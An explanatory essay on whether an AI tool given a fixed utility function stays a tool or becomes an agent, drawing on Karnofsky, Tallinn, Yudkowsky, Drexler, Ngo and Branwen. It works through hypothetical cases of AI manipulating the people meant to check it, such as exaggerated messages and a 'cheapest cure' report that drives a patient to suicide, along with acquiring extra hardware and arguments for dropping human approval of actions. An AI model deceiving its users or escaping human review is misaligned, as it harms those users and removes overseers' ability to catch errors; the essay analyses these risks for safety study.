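# Giving an AI tool a fixed utility function: whether it can serve its users, and whether it becomes an agent

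## What a utility function is, and how a tool differs from an agent

A utility function is a rule that assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe how people choose, or how they ought to. AI researchers use them to define what counts as a good result for a program. A program with a utility function can score the options and let a person decide among them, or it can carry out the top-scoring option itself. AI safety researchers have long disagreed about whether showing people the scores avoids dangers that come with acting on them, and about whether anyone can write a function that matches what a system's users care about.

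### Scoring flights

Suppose a travel assistant looks for flights, and its programmer has decided that a flight loses one point for each euro of the fare and twenty points for each hour of travel. The utility of a flight is then −(price + 20 × hours).

| Flight | Price (euros) | Travel time | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 10 h | −400 |
| B | 300 | 4 h | −380 |
| C | 150 | 14 h | −430 |

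B comes out on top although it costs twice as much as C, because the ten hours it saves count for 200 euros.

Travel times are rarely certain, and for uncertain outcomes decision theorists use expected utility, the average of the utilities of all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the formula for an act a as EU(a) = Σ Pₐ(o) · U(o), where the sum runs over all outcomes o, Pₐ(o) is the probability of o given the act, and U(o) is its utility. Suppose B has a one-in-five chance of a missed connection, which would add ten hours. Its expected utility is then 0.8 × (−380) + 0.2 × (−580) = −420, so A now ranks higher.

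When outcomes depend on chance, ranking them is not enough to choose an action. The same Stanford Encyclopedia entry shows this with an umbrella and a 60% chance of rain. If a dry walk with free hands has a utility of 10, carrying the umbrella 5 and getting wet 0, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. If the numbers are 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home is better, 4.4 to 4. Only the relative sizes of the gaps matter, so the travel assistant could count in cents or add a thousand points to every flight without changing its advice. The figure of 20 per hour does affect those gaps, so it is a substantive guess about the traveller, and if it is wrong, the program can give bad advice even when the programmer has ranked the outcomes correctly.

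Philosophers disagree about what the numbers measure. Bentham took utility to be pleasure or happiness, John Broome takes it to be objective betterness, and most decision theorists now treat it as a measure of preference. In the travel assistant, utility measures whatever the programmer specified.

A maximiser is a system that picks the action with the highest expected utility among all those it can find. Comparing three flights this way is a routine calculation. If the same program also considers trains, split tickets and bookings it can cancel later, it may pick an option the programmer never thought about when choosing the formula.

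### Showing the ranking or buying the ticket

The tool version of the assistant displays the table, while the agent version buys B. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this distinction in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group working on AI risk. A forum reposted the critique as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. In his account, both programs first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given their data. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including what the action would lead to and which alternatives also score well, while the agent executes the action. Karnofsky was arguing that tools are much safer than agents, but the distinction is useful even if one rejects that argument.

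The practical difference shows when the function leaves something out. For example, B might depart at five in the morning, and the traveller might hate early starts, but the formula doesn't include departure times. A traveller looking at the table notices the early departure and takes A, whereas the agent has already paid for B.

An oracle is harder to classify as a tool or an agent. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines it as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. That looks just like a tool from the outside, but sources disagree about what is inside. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) treats an oracle as an agent whose designers restrict it to giving answers. Karnofsky understood the word in much the same way, and therefore insisted that a tool, which has no utility function driving it, is not an oracle. Nick Bostrom's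 book *Superintelligence* allows for both kinds of oracle, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 15*. It is simplest to call any system an oracle if its only output is answers, and to ask separately what produces them.

### Driving and fitted utility functions

Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps has no utility that it seeks to maximise. This claim is about the whole program, including the display. The program uses scores to select the route at the top of the screen, but no part of it chooses what to display in order to raise the score. Karnofsky added that one could still fit a utility function to its actions, as one could to any set of actions.

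Much of the later argument depends on a distinction in that remark between driving and fitted utility functions. A system computes a driving utility function and uses it to select what it does, whereas an observer infers a fitted utility function from behaviour afterwards. Suppose an observer sees a traveller choose A from the three flights above and assumes that the traveller trades money against time at a constant rate. A beats B only if an hour is worth less than 16.67 euros to the traveller, and it beats C only if an hour is worth more than 12.50. The observer now has a fitted function that places the value of an hour within a range of about four euros. But the traveller may not have made this calculation and may have chosen A just because they like the airline.

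If the observer puts no limits on the form of the function, one that assigns 1 to whatever the system did and 0 to everything else will always fit, but it predicts nothing. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a way to test whether describing a system as having a goal helps predict its behaviour. It compares "device" descriptions, which map inputs to outputs, with "agent" descriptions, which combine a goal with the assumption that the system mostly acts well in pursuit of it. In the paper's test world, a triangle moves on a grid among walls and four coloured balloons. Each device description is a table that gives the next move for every combination of the last move and the cell ahead, and there are about 10¹⁴ such tables. There are only four agent descriptions, one for each balloon. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule shifts probability towards whichever family better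 predicts the triangle's path. Some paths were classified as devices and others as agents. The researchers acknowledge that the result is relative to an observer. It shows which kind of description better predicts the behaviour, but not what is in the system's code.

An observer has to rely mostly on choices to study a person's preferences, but can also look inside a program. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) makes this point about language models, whose computation from a menu of options to a choice can be inspected in a way that a human's cannot. Inspection is useful because a utility function that fits a system's choices well can still mislead. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the pairwise choices of seven language models in four domains, such as animals and countries, and the fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.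 The paper nevertheless reports a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether trained systems have utility functions that drive their behaviour at all.

European law covers both cases. The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes systems with "explicit or implicit objectives", and the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) reproduce that definition. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) explains that, under the guidelines, a developer encodes an explicit objective directly, while an implicit one can be deduced from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions.

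### One query or a whole future

The forum post *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* asks how a tool ordered to optimise a function differs from an agent programmed with the same function. They differ in who carries out the result and in how long the function stays in force.

The travel assistant in its tool form applies its function to one search and then stops using it. A reader commenting on Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) described a purer case, a program that receives axioms and a statement and looks for a proof or disproof. Its utility is 1/T, where T is the time until the correct output, and it returns to its initial state after each problem. Another commenter called the program a tool, even though a utility function drives it, because the function exists for only one problem at a time.

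A utility function can also cover everything from now on. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) sets out the standard form, in which the agent's utility function scores whole histories of interaction and the agent picks the action with the highest expected sum of present and future utility, u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ and so on, where γ is a discount factor below 1. If the travel assistant has this kind of function and works for the same traveller for years, its score for A will include a voucher from A's airline worth 50 euros on the next trip. At γ = 0.9 the voucher adds 45 points, which raises A to −355, above B. The assistant now recommends A, even though A would still come second for today's trip alone, because the score also counts what happens after this query ends.

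*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a goal-directed system needs a persistent state to keep track of which goal it is pursuing, since it could as well have had the opposite one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses persistence to sort AI systems, and classified the systems of the time as tools because they answered single prompts and kept no objective from one interaction to the next. That classification was already too sweeping when the paper appeared in August 2025. Four months earlier, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) had profiled a language model with access to software tools that could carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision.

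### Hard cases

Writers disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. It counts as one under Russell and Norvig's textbook definition, one of seven that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect, because it senses the temperature and switches the heating. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that some authors accept this and others hold that a thermostat only behaves as if it were an agent. Orseau and colleagues put it on the boundary, because the rule "if it is too cold, heat" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that it is not an agent, because it compares two temperatures but cannot appraise whether anything is significant.

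*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. One can test whether a system meets this definition by changing what its actions do. If a heater were rewired to cool the room, its thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

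The definitions divide differently over chess and Go programs. Karnofsky listed the chess engine Rybka among tools, since it can display its candidate moves and leave the playing to a person. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls a chess program goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. The definitions also disagree about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose policy network proposes moves straight from the position without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues observe that a mechanical description of this network would be a vast list of numbers, whereas the goal of winning at Go describes it in a few words, which strongly favors describing it as an agent. Under Kenton and colleagues' test, a learned policy of this kind is generally not an agent once training ends, because its weights no longer change. Neither verdict is mistaken, because Orseau and colleagues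 look for the description that best predicts the system, while Kenton and colleagues look for what would make it behave differently.

A route planner is less clearly a tool when a driver follows every spoken turn. The driver could choose another route but never does, and for this reason a commenter on *Superintelligence 15* put GPS driving assistants among Bostrom's "genies", systems that carry out a command and wait for the next. The same commenter put self-driving cars among the "sovereigns", which act on their own in pursuit of possibly long-range goals. That label seems too strong for a car whose passenger picks the destination. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead grade autonomy and real-world effect on scales from 0 to 5. A Waymo robotaxi gets 4 on both. AlphaGo gets 3 for autonomy but 1 for effect, because it can change nothing except a game of Go. ChatGPT-3.5 only produced text, but it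 gets 2 for effect because people act on what they read.

Showing someone an answer already affects the world, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) even calls a question-answering system in a persistent world an agent whose actions are text. An oracle can also act while it works out an answer. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) counts an oracle as agentic if it controls its own pursuit of a goal or has access to an environment. A travel assistant that reserves seats to check a fare has such access, even if the traveller only ever sees a table of results. Calling a system like this a tool or an agent is less informative than saying who carries out the top-scoring option and how long the score applies.

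### Two senses of "fixed"

A fixed utility function is one that the system's own learning and experience do not change, though its programmers may still rewrite it. Two very different designs fit this definition.

A direct objective lists what counts as good, as the formula of price plus 20 per hour does. Even if the traveller picks A over B ninety-nine times in a row, the assistant will put B on top the hundredth time, because nothing the traveller does can change the 20.

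An indirect objective is a rule such as "score flights by whatever this traveller values", which requires the system to find out what those values are. Bostrom calls the general strategy indirect normativity, which the study guide SuperSummary explains as specifying a procedure for deriving values instead of the values themselves. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a technical version in which a model such as a neural network learns a utility function from a person's choices. In the flight example, if only price and time matter, a traveller who keeps picking A must value an hour at between 12.50 and 16.67 euros. At an estimate of 15 euros, A scores −350 and the other two score −360 each, so A moves to the top. The system still has the same instruction to follow the traveller's values, and only its estimate of them has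 changed.

Some of the content stays fixed even here, because somebody has to write the rule that turns choices into values. If the traveller took A because an employer refuses to pay more than 250 euros, a rule that treats every choice as a sign of preference will produce an increasingly confident but wrong estimate of 15 euros an hour. The traveller can overrule this error when using a tool, whereas an agent buys tickets based on it.

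The rest of the debate concerns two questions. The first is whether anyone can write a fixed utility function, direct or indirect, that keeps track of what its users value. The second is what changes when a system begins to pursue the highest-scoring option instead of displaying it.

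## The case for an AI that proposes plans and leaves the acting to people

Holden Karnofsky based his 2012 case for tools on software that people already use, and his main example in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* was Google Maps. A driver who dislikes the suggested route can change the settings and get another. The program gains nothing if the driver accepts its route, so it has no incentive to deceive anyone. Karnofsky thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle roughly any intellectual task a person can, could work the same way, and that people should expect this by default because nearly all software so far had.

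### Separating the answer from the action

Karnofsky's tool and agent both calculate the best action, but the tool then displays the result while the agent executes it. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can build either one. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its candidate answers with a score beside each. Karnofsky called it a category error to say that a program that only lists options wants something. Such a program may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but that is an ordinary mistake and involves no deception.

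He expected large benefits from this. People could inspect the system's reasoning and test a utility function by reading the plans it favours before giving it to any agent. A tool this capable might even help researchers work out how to build a safe agent.

Karnofsky's evidence that the steps can be separated was that they are separate in most existing software. He also had an intuition, though not a highly confident one, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring actions before executing one. Neural networks such as AlphaGo's policy network complicate this. The network attaches a probability to each move, and its operators can easily keep it from playing any of them. But it never works out a move's consequences, so it can't provide the readable summary that was supposed to let people judge the advice. Karnofsky accepted that some "black box" designs might rule out a tool mode,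 but replied that most of them would also rule out the Singularity Institute's own plan of giving an agent a carefully designed goal.

Karnofsky answered three objections in advance. One was the common assumption that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that such a program would have to be an agent. He replied that a tool could take part in an improvement process that stops after a set number of rounds and yields another tool. He also thought that any program able to improve its own general intelligence would already be powerful enough to be extremely useful without improving itself.

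Another worry was that a system might take dangerous actions to gather data for its scores. Karnofsky answered that a tool treats its data set as fixed, and if more data would help, it can print what it would collect and why. People could then stop reviewing particular kinds of request once those had proved safe. This is sensible, but the tool would then be collecting some data on its own.

Karnofsky argued that a team reckless enough to launch an agent to outrun its rivals would not stop to apply a theory of safe goals, and that the remedy would be security measures that prevent the launch. This answers the Singularity Institute, which worked on such a theory, but it does not show that people will resist the competitive pressure to build agents.

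### The program on paper

Karnofsky had already sketched his tool as a short program while corresponding with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains a call and six weeks of emails in which they argued about it. The program runs as follows.

1. `construct_utility_function` turns the user's request into a utility function. Karnofsky assumed that it understands a speaker about as well as a person does.
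2. A loop goes through a fixed list of all possible actions.
3. For each action, `prediction_function` calculates the outcome from a fixed data set, which is larger than any human could process.
4. The utility function gives that outcome a number.
5. If the number is the highest so far, the program stores the action as the leader.
6. `report` displays the final leader, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

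Suppose a traveller asks this program for the cheapest of the three flights. The first line builds a function equal to minus the price. Flight A is the best so far at −200, B scores lower at −300, and C replaces A at −150. The report shows C and its fourteen hours of travel. The traveller finds that too long and asks for the fastest flight instead, so the first line builds a new function, minus the hours, and the report shows B.

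This tool contains a utility function and searches for its maximum, just as an agent would. Karnofsky's statement that a tool has no driving utility function is therefore true only in a narrower sense. The program builds the function afresh from each request and applies it to flights the traveller might take, not to its own output. A commenter on Karnofsky's critique similarly described the tool as a decision procedure that receives new utilities on every run and returns an action without performing it. If a programmer replaced the list of flights with a list of possible screens to show the traveller, the same six lines would describe an agent that acts on the traveller, so the dispute is about what the function is applied to.

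Karnofsky asked Tallinn which of these functions was supposed to be dangerous, and Tallinn chose `prediction_function`, calling it "a rug" that hid all the potential problems. Tallinn argued that a system that outperforms people at every intellectual task must have an extraordinarily capable predictor, and he asked what would stop it from, for example, taking over more computing hardware to answer a hard question. Karnofsky replied that comparing actions means estimating their consequences without performing them, which people do all the time. He saw the predictor as a formula that turns data into a forecast and has no way to interfere with the world. His reply is convincing if the predictor is a calculation on fixed data and fixed hardware, but less so if the system makes its forecasts by running experiments or writing new programs. Yoshua Bengio has since proposed training a predictor to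 have no preferences about outcomes, which would be one way to build this component.

Tallinn also objected that anyone could connect the tool to a trivial "master" program that keeps asking for the best action and carries it out. His example was a loop that asks which data packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy and that the tool would be enormously dangerous, since it would help users get whatever they wanted. He worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about a runaway program. His claim that tools are safe therefore applies only to users who have good intentions and let others check what they do.

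Tallinn still doubted that events would go this way. The first AGI would have to be a tool, have no side effects, and be impossible to use for building another kind of AGI. He gave that combination less than a 10% chance based only on the number of conditions, and probably less than 1% after considering other evidence.

### Four unexplained components

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, responded to the same program in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He listed four components that Karnofsky had left unexplained: one that understands what the user wants, a model of the world, a planner, and something that explains the plan to the user. He argued that building them takes much the same skills as building a safe agent, because the two systems would be far more alike inside than outside.

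The planner cannot work as written, because no computer can loop through all possible actions in an open-ended problem. Even a Rubik's Cube allows eighteen turns at each step, which makes about 10²⁵ sequences of twenty moves. Yudkowsky points out that computer scientists took thirty years to write a program that solves any position in at most twenty. A practical planner uses shortcuts, so its answer depends on both the utility function and which plans its shortcuts generate easily. To do better than people on hard problems, it may need to do original research and write its own code. All this is a problem for the tool Karnofsky hoped for, though not for Google Maps. His tool would be far more capable, and nobody could list its possible proposals in advance.

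In the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky made his suggestion more precise using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal maximiser. If programmers had a workable approximation of AIXI, they could use it to compute a plan and then "print" it with a fixed algorithm not driven by a utility function. People would study the printout, adjust the program until the plans looked safe, and carry them out by other means.

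Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts its sensory input by combining a huge number of programs, and that nobody knows what those programs represent. Its plans are bare output signals, so a fixed printing algorithm would have nothing readable to print. Karnofsky replied that he could make no sense of Google Maps' internal calculations either, yet he could get what he needed from the map on the screen. Yudkowsky doubted that this would carry over to more complex systems. He noted that the algorithm that won the Netflix Prize for film recommendations blended 107 others, and that its reasons for any one suggestion would be much harder to extract. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good interfaces for doing that, but neither man produced evidence. Yudkowsky granted that a planner might have thoughts that people can read directly, though he expected it to be hard to build.

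He also argued that even the part of the program that only displays results needs a model of the user's values. Every plan has countless effects, so a report can't list them all, and the program needs such a model to select the ones its user cares about. For example, if two plans would get someone's grandmother out of a burning house but one would destroy her music collection, the report should mention the music.

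### The cheapest cure for a disease

Some recommendations are hard to judge even when the report is honest. The only justification for a pawn move by the chess computer Deep Blue was a search tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, a doctor could not tell by reading it whether the protein would fold as predicted. The natural fix is to give higher scores to plans that users can understand. Yudkowsky's main argument is that the program then starts to choose its words for their effect on the reader, and the reader becomes part of what it optimises.

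He illustrates this with an example from a forum commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will unavoidably die soon, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the patient will respond by committing suicide, which would get rid of the disease at no cost.

What goes wrong depends on what the program scores.

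| What the program scores | What could come out on top |
|---|---|
| Each treatment, assuming the patient follows it | A "treatment" that kills the patient, with death shown as the result |
| Each message, by how cheaply the disease disappears | A false message that drives the patient to suicide |
| Each message, by how accurate the patient's beliefs turn out to be | A prophecy of death that brings itself about |
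| Each message, by how happy the patient becomes | A message that persuades the patient to take drugs |

The first row is Karnofsky's program. Its utility function is as bad as the one in the second row, because the request included cost but not survival. But the patient sees death listed as the predicted outcome, rejects the plan and asks again. In the other rows this check fails, because the program chose the message for its effect on the person meant to check it.

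Karnofsky's check can also miss problems. If a cheap drug damages the kidneys after ten years and the summary covers only the first five, the patient has no reason to object. But this failure comes from an incomplete summary and does not require the program to manipulate anybody.

### Explaining without persuading

Yudkowsky's example works only if the program scores its messages, and a designer can build one that doesn't. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposes one way to do this, which is to have an adviser optimise results on the assumption that the client follows the advice.

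The flights show why this matters. Suppose the traveller intends to take C, with a utility of −430, and the program recommends B, with −380. If p is the probability that the traveller switches to B after reading a message m, a program that scores messages calculates

EU(m) = p × (−380) + (1 − p) × (−430).

A plain description of B might persuade the traveller half the time, for a score of −405. A message that exaggerates the risk of delays on C might succeed nine times in ten, for a score of −385, so the program chooses the exaggerated message. Under Drexler's rule, the program scores B as if the traveller had already taken it, which gives −380 whatever the message. The probability p is no longer part of the calculation, so raising it doesn't improve the score.

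Drexler also suggests that an adviser offer several options with their costs, benefits and risks, and leave out only those that another option beats on every count. All three flights would stay on the list, because the cheaper ones take longer. An eleven-hour flight for 320 euros would be left out, since A is cheaper and faster. The programmer would no longer have to guess what an hour is worth to the traveller.

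The rule works only if the program predicts what happens when people carry out an action, rather than what happens when the program outputs it. A commenter on Karnofsky's critique drew this distinction. The second kind of prediction includes the effects of the message itself, such as the despair of a patient who reads that death is certain. Drexler also acknowledges that his rule does nothing to make the options good. A harmful plan can still rank highly if the program assesses its consequences badly.

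Market competition can also bring back manipulation. If customers choose the adviser they find most appealing, developers will select for appeal even though the program doesn't score it. Drexler expects this and compares it to news stories written to get attention. The same could happen with a supposedly fixed explanation if its developers keep adjusting it to improve users' ratings.

For some questions, users don't need to rely on the AI's explanation. A separate program can check every step of a machine-checkable proof, so it makes no difference how the AI found the proof or what it tells the user about it. Researchers used such a proof to verify an entire operating system kernel, seL4, though the work took about 20 person-years.

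The user still has to read what the theorem states. It might state, for example, that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, which guarantees nothing for larger inputs. Most practical advice does not come with a theorem. A laboratory can test the cancer protein before any patient takes it, but a company that asks for a ten-year strategy has to rely much more on the adviser's predictions.

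### Many services with no overall goal

Karnofsky became more worried about AI over the following years. In 2012 he had guessed that experts had strong reasons for their lack of concern, and he thought the difference between tools and agents was likely one of them. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explains that he gave up this guess as he got to know the field better. He changed his mind about what the experts knew, which does not settle whether the pseudocode would be safe.

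Drexler's broader argument puts less weight on having a person carry out the plan. He argues that general capability doesn't require a single general agent, because a large collection of AI services could supply it, each with a bounded task and bounded resources. His standard example is translation. A translation system might benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task is still to turn one text into another. If developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, they will tend to remove any computation it spends on other aims, because that computation is wasted.

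The collection of services becomes general because some of them develop new services. AI research consists of tasks such as designing algorithms and testing components, and Drexler argues that AI can gradually automate these like other human tasks. Better components then speed up the next round of research. In this picture, AI improves itself through the research process as a whole, so no program has to rewrite itself.

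He describes how an engineering design service might work. One component talks with the client, and another turns the client's wishes into technical specifications. Others generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them against the requirements, and the designs that pass go on to further screening. Each part may optimise very hard, but none has the task of improving its own structure or maximising a utility function over the state of the world. Unlike Karnofsky, he allows some services to be agents, as long as their tasks are limited.

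Drexler adds that a system made up of maximisers need not be a maximiser itself. A voting paradox shows how. Suppose three services vote on the flights. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each ranking fits a utility function, but two of the three services prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No utility function can describe the group's preferences, because A would need a higher utility than itself. The example shows only that goal-directed parts don't guarantee one overall goal, and the group could still make harmful decisions. Drexler also warns that AI services could empower malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to build.

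The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who discussed the model with Drexler at length, argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. His example was writing the essay itself, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He could not see how separate services would divide up that work. He also pointed out that systems trained as a whole were already outperforming systems whose parts and connections people had designed.

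Drexler mostly had specialised systems in mind, but a single language model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. This supports Ngo's doubts about dividing up the work. It weakens Drexler's safety argument less, because a developer can still give a general model one limited job at a time.

The service that coordinates the others is a harder case for Drexler. This overseer would need broad knowledge of the world to combine services for a task nobody has planned for, and it might have to follow a project for months or years. If it is goal-directed, it can use every other service to pursue its goal. Ngo also describes how a company might gradually end up with such a system. Once its chief executive can no longer improve on the AI's advice, the company has little reason to keep a person in that role, and it may end up with a combined system told to maximise shareholder value.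 Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous, and by Ngo's account he considers it more relevant than other threats. Ngo expected him to propose building the overseer out of bounded services too. Their disagreement would then be about whether such an overseer could compete with an undivided one.

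## The case for giving a tool a goal and letting it act

The company in Ngo's scenario ends up with an agent because the person in charge no longer adds anything. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that users will make the same choice in nearly every field, because an agent that does the job is worth more to them than a tool that describes how to do it. Branwen also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what it learns from.

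### Results instead of advice

People usually ask for advice because they want a result. Advice is a poor substitute for action mainly when it goes out of date quickly or when the user doesn't care how the job gets done. In one of Branwen's examples, an investor wants a program that makes the trade, because nobody can read advice on which share to buy for the next few microseconds in time to use it. A traveller choosing among three flights loses much less by reading a table, since the flights will still be available in ten minutes.

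A system with a goal can also account for effects that advice to individuals leaves out. Branwen mentions Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes every trip slower. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city by one of two routes. The first has a narrow stretch followed by a wide one, and the second has the reverse. A wide stretch always takes 45 minutes, while a narrow one takes n/100 minutes when n drivers use it. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. The city then opens an instant shortcut that lets drivers take both narrow stretches. Every navigation app recommends it, so each narrow stretch takes 40 minutes and every trip takes 80. No driver can save time by ignoring the app, because a wide stretch would take 45 minutes instead of 40.

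A system with the goal of shortening the average trip could keep everyone off the shortcut and bring the time back to 65 minutes. It would have to hide the shortcut from each driver, because any one of them could cross the city in 40 minutes if the others stayed away. The drivers would gain as a group but lose the honest display of options that Karnofsky valued in Google Maps.

YouTube made a similar change when it replaced a program that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Branwen quotes the work's lead author, who called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". The new program served YouTube's objective better, but we can't tell from that whether viewers wanted to be led to a different state.

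Branwen calls Google Maps a "secret agent". Google almost certainly tests different versions on its users and keeps those that increase use, so the business as a whole pursues user traffic and advertising revenue through the app. The label fits the company better than the route planner, which only scores routes. But Branwen's point weakens Karnofsky's main example, because the company's choices also affect what drivers see.

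### The cost of waiting for approval

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how much a whole process speeds up when one part of it does. If a part takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Suppose a job takes two hours, one for the AI's work and one for a person's approval. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.005) ≈ 1.98 times faster, and even an infinitely fast AI would only double the job's speed.

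| Speed-up of the AI's part | AI's time | Total time with approval | Speed-up of the whole job | Further speed-up from dropping approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 60 min | 120 min | 1× | 2× |
| 2× | 30 min | 90 min | 1.33× | 3× |
| 10× | 6 min | 66 min | 1.82× | 11× |
| 100× | 0.6 min | 60.6 min | 1.98× | 101× |

As the AI gets faster, its owner gains more by no longer having a person approve its actions, and a tool asked how to speed up the work might recommend this. Branwen adds that the gain may eventually justify replacing the person with an AI that is worse in other respects. High-frequency trading firms reached this point long ago. They can't keep many people in the loop, so when a program goes wrong, it can lose a lot of money before anyone works out the problem.

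The delay depends on how often the system needs a person's approval. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes AI agents that ran whole studies with human participants, from the first idea to the manuscript. It reports about 17 hours of computing per study, not counting data collection, whereas people can need weeks or months. The agents that analysed the data worked for eight and a half hours on average and went through 72 cycles of acting and checking the result. If a person took ten minutes to approve each cycle, the approvals would add twelve hours. Approving only the plan at the start and the paper at the end might add one or two. Amdahl's law is therefore a strong argument against approving every step, but a much weaker one against Karnofsky's tool, which proposes a complete plan. However, a complete plan is harder to judge than a single step.

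People can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", human players compete with the help of chess programs. According to Branwen, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested, and around 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. But chess is an unusually favourable case for agents, because the programmer can state the goal exactly and the player knows nothing more about it than the program does. A traveller may know much that a travel assistant doesn't, such as how they feel about early mornings.

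### Choosing what to learn from

Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material fails. An engineer who tests random temperatures needs roughly a thousand tests to find the answer to within a degree. A system that chooses its own tests can start at 500, move to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range, which takes ten tests because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In problems like this, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε if they are random, where ε is the permitted error, but only with log(1/ε) if they are well chosen. Branwen cites this result from the literature on active learning, in which a program selects its own training examples.

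In Go, for example, DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves in human games, then let it play against itself. According to Branwen, self-play raised it from professional to superhuman strength, partly because AlphaGo could explore positions that never occurred in the human games. Programs that learn only from human games can struggle badly against an opponent who mirrors their moves, because good players avoid that strategy and the data contain hardly any examples of it.

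However, Branwen counts many things as actions. In this sense, a network acts when it chooses which words of a sentence to process further, how long to compute or which examples to train on. Karnofsky's tool could do all of this, because none of it affects anything outside the computer. AlphaGo's self-play also took place inside a simulated game, and the finished program can display a move for someone else to play. Only experiments in the outside world require the system to act there. A tool can print a request for those, as Karnofsky suggested, so it mainly loses the time it spends waiting for an answer.

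### An agent that can choose to only answer

Branwen also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match or beat a tool. An agent can restrict itself to answering questions, and then it does as well as the tool. When some other action would help, it can take that action and do better. In symbols, if T is the set of answers a tool can give and S is everything an agent can do, including giving those answers, then

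max EU(x) over S ≥ max EU(x) over T,

because adding options never lowers the highest score.

The proof holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help and looks far enough ahead for its exploration to be worthwhile. An agent that books thousands of trips can learn from complaints that it should ask before buying a non-refundable ticket. It can't learn this way to avoid a mistake that nobody can undo, because it would have to make the mistake first.

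The inequality also compares scores under a single utility function, so it shows that users are better off only if that function matches what they want. Suppose flight B leaves at five in the morning and the traveller would pay 60 euros to avoid that. The assistant's function still gives B −380 and A −400, but the traveller's own values put B at −440. If the assistant displays the table, the traveller takes A. An agent could also just display the table, but it buys B because that scores −380 instead of −400. This is 20 points better than the tool's result under the assistant's function, but 40 points worse by the traveller's values. People who favour tools doubt that anyone can write a function that matches the user's values, so the proof assumes the point in dispute.

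Another, smaller problem is that an agent limiting itself to messages still chooses them by their expected results, so unlike Karnofsky's tool, it has a reason to mislead.

An agent with a slightly wrong function can still be the better choice. If the function ranks a five o'clock departure first in one booking out of twenty, the traveller loses 40/20 = 2 points per booking on average because of the error. At 20 points an hour, that equals six minutes, so a traveller who spends longer than this on the table would do better to let the agent buy. This is the most convincing form of the usefulness argument, and it applies to a lot of ordinary work. It doesn't apply to systems whose worst mistakes are irreversible, since one such mistake can outweigh all the time saved.

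### Personal agents in 2026

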